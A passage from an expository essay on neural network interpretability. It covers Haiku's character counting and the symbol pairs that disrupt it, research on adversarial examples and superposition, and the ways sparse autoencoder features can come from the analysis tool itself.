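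The test has a weakness because every line had the same width limit. A line with 60 characters always had about 90 left, so a probe for the count could have been detecting the remaining space instead. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the limit. The same problem arose when one hospital supplied all the tumours and another supplied all the normal tissue.

### Distance along a curve

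Haiku's count complicates the test of structural match. Its states are similar for neighbouring counts, opposed for counts farther apart, and somewhat similar again for counts even farther apart. The straight-line distance between two states therefore doesn't always increase with the difference between their counts, though the distance along the curve does.

However, Newman's objection applies to this choice of distance, because distances along a curve drawn through 150 random points in numerical order would also preserve that order. The evidence in Haiku's favour is that neighbouring counts have similar states, which they would not if the points were random, and that changing the state changes the line break.

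Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested more directly whether curves matter. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged its activity for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activity from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The same happened with months, letters and ages. Halfway along some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any possible answer.

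Part of this result follows from the method, since the curve passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for changes to the activity that would make the answers follow a natural path, and the states they found traced the bends of the original curve.

Describing a curved feature as a set of separate directions can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues analysed Haiku with a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder and found ten dictionary entries for the number of characters so far in a line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two entries were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them.

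Someone who studied only one of these entries might take it for a detector of the middle of a line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders often break up curves this way but less neatly. Some entries cover small stretches, and others overlap redundantly. They argue that changing a single entry often works badly because it pushes the activity off the curve. Haiku's ten entries seem less arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, though some entries also depended on the width of the line.

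### Larger numbers, wider ranges

The ranges of Haiku's ten entries get wider as the count grows. Animals' sense of number has the same property. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes neurons in humans, monkeys and crows that each respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, and less selectively when that number is large. Behaviour follows Weber's law, which holds that the smallest noticeable difference Δ*I* grows in proportion to the quantity *I*:

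Δ*I* / *I* = constant.

For groups of 4 to 30 dots, shown too briefly to count, this constant averaged 0.55 for both people and monkeys and 1.42 for crows. At 0.55, a viewer needs a difference of 5 or 6 dots to tell a group from one of 10, and a difference of 11 dots to tell it from one of 20.

The ranges widen because of how the network counts, since the hundredth character on a line has as definite a position as the tenth. This doesn't make the count observer-relative, because an imprecise measurement of length still measures length. A feature can be world-structured even when its precision depends on the network.

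### Seven pairs of symbols

People misjudge lengths in predictable ways. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Gurnee and colleagues used what they had learned about how Haiku counts to look for a similar illusion in text.

The researchers checked what else the attention heads important for counting did in a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which record changes to code, they attended to the symbols @@ instead. These symbols separate line numbers from the code that follows, so it can make sense to start counting there rather than at the beginning of the line.

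The researchers then put @@ into the aluminum sentence, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads split their attention weight between the newline and the @@, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break.

To check whether any stray symbols would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Half the pairs repeated one character. Most reduced the newline's probability moderately from its original 0.79, but the newline usually remained the most likely next token. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than pairs of different ones. Seven pairs stood out for disrupting the prediction substantially:

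- @@
- \>\>
- }}
- ||
- ;|
- two backticks
- a backtick followed by a comma

Most of these seem to come from code or to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Symbols from code might instead have made it less likely that the text was fixed-width prose, in which case a lower probability for the newline would be reasonable, but a further experiment makes this explanation less plausible. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku multiple-choice questions about which text was shorter, and @@ changed its answers whatever the order of the choices. But if the text after the @@ was longer than the other choice, Haiku picked the other choice as shorter. This is what we would expect if it was measuring from the @@ instead of from the start.

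These experiments measured the heads' weights and the model's predictions, but not the count itself. Reading the count with a probe after adding @@ would show whether it had restarted. Restoring the correct count with the same substitution as before should then bring back the line break. Kirschhock and Nieder (2022) did something like the first step with crows in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity into number*. They trained crows to peck as many times as a display indicated, and brain activity before the pecking predicted whether the crows would plan too many pecks or too few.

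### When a count is wrong

If @@ does make Haiku miscount, this is a misfire. The aluminum line has 42 characters for anyone who counts them, and number is on Locke's list of primary qualities. The count also passes Bennett's test, because whether a line fits a 50-column printout doesn't depend on how it looks to anybody. The same line would then affect Haiku and a person differently, but that doesn't make the count observer-relative, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make length a secondary quality.

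Berkeley's point about units applies here, since the same line has a different length in characters, words or tokens. But once we choose to count characters, Haiku's count is wrong if it differs from the actual number in the line.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* defines misrepresentation in a way that fits this case. An internal state misrepresents a property if it leads the rest of the system, working as usual, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This can happen because something goes wrong in producing the state, or because the input is unlike those the system learned from. Harding notes that some philosophers would not count the second kind as misrepresentation. The @@ case seems to be of this second kind, since the heads respond to @@ in a way that works well in git diffs.

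Harding also thinks that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Yetman rejects this requirement. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will still guide a driver who stays on them, so success and failure don't depend on accuracy alone. Likewise, a missing line break doesn't prove that the count was wrong, because the model might have gotten the limit wrong or predicted a shorter word.

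Observer-relative features can misfire too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what controls whether Haiku answers questions about people. By default, a group of features makes it reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and Haiku answers. Haiku normally declines to answer about the unknown Michael Batkin, but when researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that he plays chess. This can also happen without intervention when Haiku recognises a name but has no other information about the person, because the feature wrongly suppresses the default and Haiku makes something up.

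Michael Jordan is a known entity for Haiku because of the text it was trained on, and he might not be for a model with different training. The "known entity" feature is therefore observer-relative, and the observer is the model itself. The feature can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on whether the model has the information it needs to answer. The line count can also be wrong, but unlike the "known entity" feature, it tracks something that is the same for every observer.

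### The text as the object

The number of characters in a line is a property of the text, and in most of the earlier cases the text was part of the channel between the world and the model. The Gettysburg Address is the same speech in lines of 40 characters or 60. If the question is what Lincoln said, a feature for line length would be a channel artefact, as a feature for the scanner would be if the question were about a tumour.

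But a language model's task is to predict text, and line breaks are part of that text. The count is accurate about them, just as a feature in Christiano and colleagues' vault example could be accurate about the footage without tracking the diamond.

If the text is the object, the tokeniser is the channel through which the model receives it. The tokeniser hides the characters, and Haiku's early layers partly recover them by using what the model has learned about the length of each token. To test further whether the feature tracks characters, a researcher could compare two lines of 42 characters, one made of a few long tokens and the other of many short ones. A feature for the number of characters should have nearly the same value at the end of both lines, while a feature that counted tokens would have different values.

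## Image patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Some of the patterns that image classifiers use are harder to check than Haiku's character counts, because people cannot see them. By 2014, researchers knew that a change too small for anyone to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a photograph. They called the altered photographs adversarial examples and mostly blamed flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the cause lay partly in ordinary photographs, which contain faint patterns that really do predict what is in the picture. On their account, classifiers learn to use these patterns, and a tiny change can reverse them.

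### Bold patterns and faint ones

Ilyas and colleagues start with a task that has two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. They call any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number a feature, whether or not a network computes it. They scale each one so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, which means that for some *ρ* above 0,

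E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*,

where E stands for the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the most damaging change *δ* from an allowed set Δ. For some *γ* above 0,

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*,

where the minimum runs over every *δ* in Δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but fails the second even with *γ* = 0.

A simple case shows what makes a feature fragile. Suppose *f* measures a picture along a single direction, and pictures normally vary along that direction with standard deviation *s*. Because *f* has a variance of 1, a change of length *ε* can shift it by up to *ε*/*s*. The worst change therefore reduces the average agreement from *ρ* to

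*ρ* − *ε*/*s*.

If two patterns each have *ρ* = 0.3 and *ε* is 0.5, a bold pattern with *s* = 5 keeps an agreement of 0.2, while a faint one with *s* = 0.2 falls to −2.2 and so points firmly to the wrong class. Both patterns predict the label equally well in unaltered photographs, and ordinary training rewards only that. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to mislead it as much as possible, favours the bold pattern.

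### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful patterns too faint for people to see. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and ships.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training photograph and altered the photograph very slightly, until the classifier put it in that class.
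3. They labelled the altered photograph with the wrong class. To a person, the result looks like a set of normal photographs with mistaken labels.
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The changes were tiny. The largest change allowed, if spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 brightness values, would move each value by about 2 steps out of 255.

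In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose each picture's wrong label at random. In the other, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labeled "frog". They also ran both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
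|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed labels is more surprising, because the visible animals there are misleading. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. To reach 43.7 percent, the new classifier must have learned something from the alterations that also helps with unaltered photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

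The idea also helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others, since they may all have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the altered pictures, and those that learned more from them were also easier to fool with pictures altered for the original classifier.

### The replies of 2019

The journal *Distill* published six replies in August 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them all in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One reply, by Gabriel Goh, showed that when the labels are random, the alterations can also contain small amounts of visible, robust features, which a new classifier could learn from. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said this was a main reason for the version with fixed labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

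Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a gap in the definition. A visible, useful pattern combined with fragile noise that predicts nothing can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this too, but argued that such mixtures could not have produced their results. They reasoned that the alterations would have reversed only the noise, so the new classifier would have linked the visible pattern to the wrong class.

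The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 percent of the time. Alterations of the usual kind fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time. He then repeated the experiment, giving each class of altered pictures a fixed wrong label, such as "frog" for dogs. A classifier trained on these pictures labeled only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9 percent the shifted label, because it had learned the visible shapes instead. These alterations exploited quirks of a single network and contained no pattern that another network could use.

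Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. Checking whether a picture is dark or light would be a robust solution. But the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 in brightness, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, could then reverse almost any of its answers. So a network can be fragile even when the pictures contain no fragile pattern.

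Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although the original paper's title does suggest this. They meant that fixing a network's quirks would not be enough while useful but fragile patterns remain.

Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights, and measured how much an alteration changed the four networks' combined answer. A score near 1 means the four networks treated the alteration like a real change of class, and a score near 0 means it affected little besides the target. When each brightness value could move by only 1 step out of 255, 64 percent of successful alterations scored below 0.1. At 8 steps, only 0.2 percent did. The smallest alterations mostly exploit quirks of the target network,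 while larger ones mostly use patterns that other networks also learned. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two.

### Do other kinds of training find the same patterns?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubted that a pattern should count as useful if it helps only classifiers trained on labels. They made one set of pictures that kept mainly the robust features of such classifiers and another that kept mainly the non-robust ones. They used each set to train networks without labels, on matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned.

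Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same kind of training reached with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the kinds of training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This limits how general the patterns are, but it does not show that they fail to predict labels. A network trained to remove noise is likely to ignore anything as faint as noise. Training that recolours and crops pictures may destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them. People also fail to learn these patterns, and that alone does not show that the patterns are absent.

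Li and colleagues also questioned the other half of the original argument, Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on a set with mainly robust features gives a robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier got 42.2 percent of pictures right when each brightness value could change by 3 steps, but only 2.0 percent at 8 steps. An adversarially trained network still got 61.6 percent right at 8 steps. Li and colleagues infer from similar results that robust features alone are not enough to make a classifier robust. Crawford and colleagues found that the classifier had gone back to using fragile features, even though its training pictures came from a robust network. They conclude that a set of pictures does not determine which features a network will learn, because features are "defined by how the input is processed".

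### Too many features in too few dimensions

Several recent papers look for the cause of fragility in how networks store features. The arrangement that sparse autoencoders assume, with more features than dimensions, is called superposition. The features' directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so reading one also picks up a little of the others. If *h* is the network's activity, *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *v*ᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the reading for feature *j* is

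*v*ⱼ·*h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On normal pictures few features are active, so the sum stays small. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with *j* by 0.1, and an alteration raises each of them by 0.05. None has changed much, yet the reading for *j* rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made a network easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially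 trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

They also reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels, proposing that the altered pictures contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a part of the network's computation. If they are right, a picture of a dog altered to pass as a frog need not contain any faint pattern that real frogs have. It may instead contain traces of many unrelated features that together raise the reading for "frog".

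Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to cause fragility but not necessary for it. When their small test networks had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts to fool them succeeded. The researchers then compressed the last stage of a CIFAR-10 classifier into two dimensions. The overlaps between classes predicted how altering an image would affect the scores of classes not directly involved, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16, so superposition between classes explains much less when each class can have its own dimension.

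Other results complicate the link with adversarial training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that this training reduced the number of features by up to 60 percent in networks that sorted pictures into ten classes, but increased it by up to 100 percent in networks with only two classes. Wide networks also tended to gain features after it.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to the original one. Of the 100 features in Elimadi's toy data, 70 were thirty times weaker than the rest. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The formula *ρ* − *ε*/*s* predicts this, since weak features have a small *s*. But Elimadi made the features non-robust by making them weak, so the experiment cannot show whether fragile features in real photographs are fragile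 because they are weak.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare networks with people more directly. Starting from random noise, they produced pictures that a CIFAR-10 network classified as cats with high confidence. These pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Most of the pictures look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, and for the most robust network, the pictures for a few classes showed recognisable animals. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference between networks and people, because photographs are only some of the pictures that people would accept as cats. People also recognise cats in cartoons and in photographs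 covered in faint noise.

The evidence now favours a mixed explanation. Other researchers have reproduced the main experiment, so the existence of faint patterns that help predict labels is well established, at least for classifiers trained on labels. Quirks of individual networks also cause mistakes, and superposition can cause them in small networks. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a large network, or solved the problem of fragility. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested were far from matching human perception.

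### Invisible is not the same as unreal

The formula for usefulness uses only images and labels, so a colour-blind analyst and one with perfect sight would calculate the same value. In this respect the patterns resemble primary qualities. Locke would not have objected that they are invisible, since the particles in his physics are invisible too, and he classed colour, which people recognise at once, as a secondary quality.

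Whether people can recognise a feature is therefore a poor test of whether it tracks the world. A researcher who dismissed every feature that looked like noise would have missed patterns that can support 63.3 percent accuracy almost by themselves. A researcher who trusted every recognisable feature would have accepted the fishermen's fingers, which were not part of the fish. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

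A pattern in the photographs may not come from the animals. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on photographs from the same collections as the training pictures. If most of the frog photographs had come from one website, traces of that site's image compression would predict "frog" in both the training and test sets, and networks can detect such traces. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so some of their finest detail may come more from the software that shrank them than from fur or skin.

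Someone could test this by photographing the same animals with several cameras, processing the files in different ways, and checking whether the faint pattern for "frog" still appears in the frog pictures. A simpler test would train a classifier on altered pictures from one collection and try it on photographs that other people gathered elsewhere. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the patterns are features of the animals or channel artefacts, though they probably include some of each. Structural match is also untested, because agreement with a label shows only that a pattern is a sign of the class, as blue is a sign of a violet.

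When a network labels an altered photograph of a dog as a frog, the feature behind the label may not be misfiring in the usual sense. If the alteration added a pattern that frog photographs contain, the feature detects that pattern correctly, and the mistake is to infer that the animal photographed was a frog. The vault's camera raised the same problem, because its picture no longer showed what was on the pedestal. Nakkiran's alterations are closer to true misfires, since one network responds to the picture as if it showed a frog and no other network does.

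### What "non-robust" describes

Whether a pattern is "non-robust" depends on the set of allowed changes as well as on the pattern itself. Researchers choose that set so that people will not notice the changes, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". The faint pattern in the earlier example was non-robust with *ε* = 0.5, but with *ε* = 0.03 it would keep an agreement of 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 and count as robust. An animal that could notice anything larger than 0.03 might find the pattern obvious. The word "microscopic" similarly compares a bacterium with the limits of human sight, although the bacterium's length does not depend on anyone's eyes.

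Nakkiran objects that the definition also depends on which functions we consider, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. One function might measure an apple's redness by averaging over its skin. Another might give the same answer for every real photograph but the opposite answer for images with certain specks that no camera produces. We cannot tell from photographs alone which of the two a network has learned. Newman's objection is similar, since in both cases an unrestricted choice of functions or relations makes the claim too easy to satisfy.

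The fragility of a feature inside a network also depends on the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the answer, and brittle if it overlaps with them. Even a bold pattern could then be easy to disturb in a network that packs many features into overlapping directions. We therefore can't tell from a feature's fragility whether it tracks the object or the channel. A faint, fragile pattern might come from the texture of a frog's skin, and a large, robust one might be the logo of the website that published the photograph.

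## Features that come from the analysis tool

Unlike a website's logo, which is at least present in the photograph, a feature that a researcher reports finding inside a network may be a product of the tool used to look for it. The problem is most serious for sparse autoencoders, which generate candidate features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for.

### Training and grading a dictionary

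A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the network's activity *x* and works out how strongly each dictionary entry is active:

*a*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ).

The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction. Most versions also add a constant. Training adjusts the *w*'s, *b*'s and *d*'s together to lower the loss given earlier, ‖*x* − Σ*a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λΣ*a*ᵢ, averaged over millions of tokens. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest entries for each token.

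The loss doesn't measure how the network uses its activity or what the dictionary entries mean. Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model to label them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write a short description of each entry from up to 15 passages that strongly activated it. A second copy of the model received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry, and guessed which ones did. The entry's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

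A high score means that the description predicts when the entry is active, not necessarily that the network has learned the concept in the description.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model.

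| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Learned |

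In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of trained and randomised models about equally well. The scores separated the versions better in the smallest model, where the randomised ones scored relatively low.

What still told them apart was the variety of tokens that activated an entry. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

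*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the entry's total activity that falls on token *t*. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

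Entries from untrained networks can look convincing when read one at a time. One, from a model before training, responded to the word "papers". Its description mentioned academic papers and court documents, but its strongest example was about abrasive papers. Another, from a fully randomised model, responded to "Christian". The model-written description mentioned religion, but two of the three strongest examples were about Hans Christian Andersen.

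### Where the meaning comes from

These entries are possible because the text already has structure. A token enters the network as the same list of numbers each time it appears, and fixed random weights transform that list in much the same way. Every appearance of "papers" therefore produces similar activations, which an autoencoder can find. In the control, the token's numbers changed at each appearance, and the scores fell sharply.

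Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of strengths, nearly all of them close to zero, and the columns of *D* are directions. If a layer multiplies the input by random weights *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

*Wx* has the same few strengths as *x*, but with new directions. An autoencoder trained on *Wx* could recover them even though *W* contains no knowledge. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and experiments with small random networks suggest that these steps may even make the activity easier to describe with few entries. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

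The describing model supplies the rest. Because it was trained on English, it can turn a list of passages containing "papers" into a sentence about documents, even if the network in between represents no link between papers and courts.

The entry for "papers" has some basis in the untrained network, whose activity does vary with the word. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing a network that does little more than preserve its input. But the network did not learn the feature, and a researcher would be wrong to credit it with a concept of documents. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks and more direct measures of how abstract features are. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

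Other tools have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar exercise with 300 film reviews, in which a probe on a randomised language model's activity could partly tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It proposes accepting a result only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network than in a randomised copy. Randomising only one part of the network can also help to show where a feature arose, and using a copy from early in training can help to show when.

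### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one version the directions *d*ᵢ stayed at random values, and only the encoder learned. In a second, the encoder's directions *w*ᵢ stayed random. In a third, the directions *d*ᵢ could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

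The third version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and in another comparison it accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the activity, compared with 85 percent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

However, a direction that stays within that limit can still learn a lot. If *r* is its random starting direction and *f* is a perpendicular feature, then

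*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The first two versions are therefore stricter tests, and they accounted for only 58 and 60 percent of the variation. So training the dictionary does matter for reconstruction. It mattered less when the researchers picked the one entry that best identified a concept, such as the topic of a news story. With random directions, the chosen entries did as well as those from a fully trained dictionary in one setting, scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will fit a concept by luck.

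The researchers also made artificial data whose true features they knew, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71 percent of the variation. But while TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

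### Ninety-six dictionaries for one network

If a dictionary lists features that the network really has, training it again from a different random seed should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the entries of two such dictionaries as closely as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of entries were shared. For a smaller model, 42 percent were shared, and across nine dictionaries about 35 percent of entries still appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

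A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), had less discouraging results. It trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. The matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions and let several entries share a partner, but a one-to-one rule gave nearly the same matches. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable entries tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

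Together, the unstable entries occupied much the same region of the activity in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and nearly all came back in every run. Another 20 lay in a single plane, and each came back only about a quarter of the time. This is a version of the problem of rotated features, since the data determine the plane but not which directions within it to list.

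More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent. An older kind of autoencoder, which uses the penalty in the loss above, had almost no unstable entries but reconstructed the activity less well. To reduce the instability, the researchers also pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionaries were more stable and accounted for nearly as much of the variation.

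Stability also distinguished a trained model from a randomised one, which interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomised GPT-2, few entries were stable, yet the entries' descriptions could still score well for interpretability.

### The word "short" and the letter S

A stable entry may still mislead if every run has the same bias. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an entry for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could identify that word's first letter.

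The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activity for "short" is *s* + *u*, where *s* and *u* are perpendicular directions of length 1, *s* for "begins with S" and *u* for the word itself. Two entries, one for each direction, would reconstruct the activity perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the direction (*s* + *u*)/√2, with strength √2, would reconstruct it equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a single entry for both, and the entry for S stays off. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

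The researchers tested this with interventions. Switching off the entry for "short" made the model much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. Switching it off had little effect if they had already removed the S direction from that entry. So the information was in the network, but the dictionary represented it in the entry for "short" instead of the entry for S. A researcher who relied on the entry for S would report a failure in the network when the fault was in the tool.

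Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. In tests with artificial features, absorption appeared when one feature was active only if another was. When all the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered each of them.

A related effect is splitting, where one entry becomes several. One dictionary had separate entries for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a small l. Splitting is less harmful because the two entries together still cover all the cases.

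Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces both effects to the loss. An optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another is active, so it can't contain both "short" and a complete entry for S. Real dictionaries meet such conditions on their training text, but fail them more as the text becomes less similar. Since the loss imposes the pattern, finding it in a dictionary reveals little about the network.

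### Are features the network's units?

These findings are part of a dispute over what a dictionary is for. Paulo and Belrose recount that many researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. This would require the features to be canonical, a term Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* for a single complete list of parts that do not divide further.

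Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries for GPT-2 were complete by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether entries could be broken down further, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

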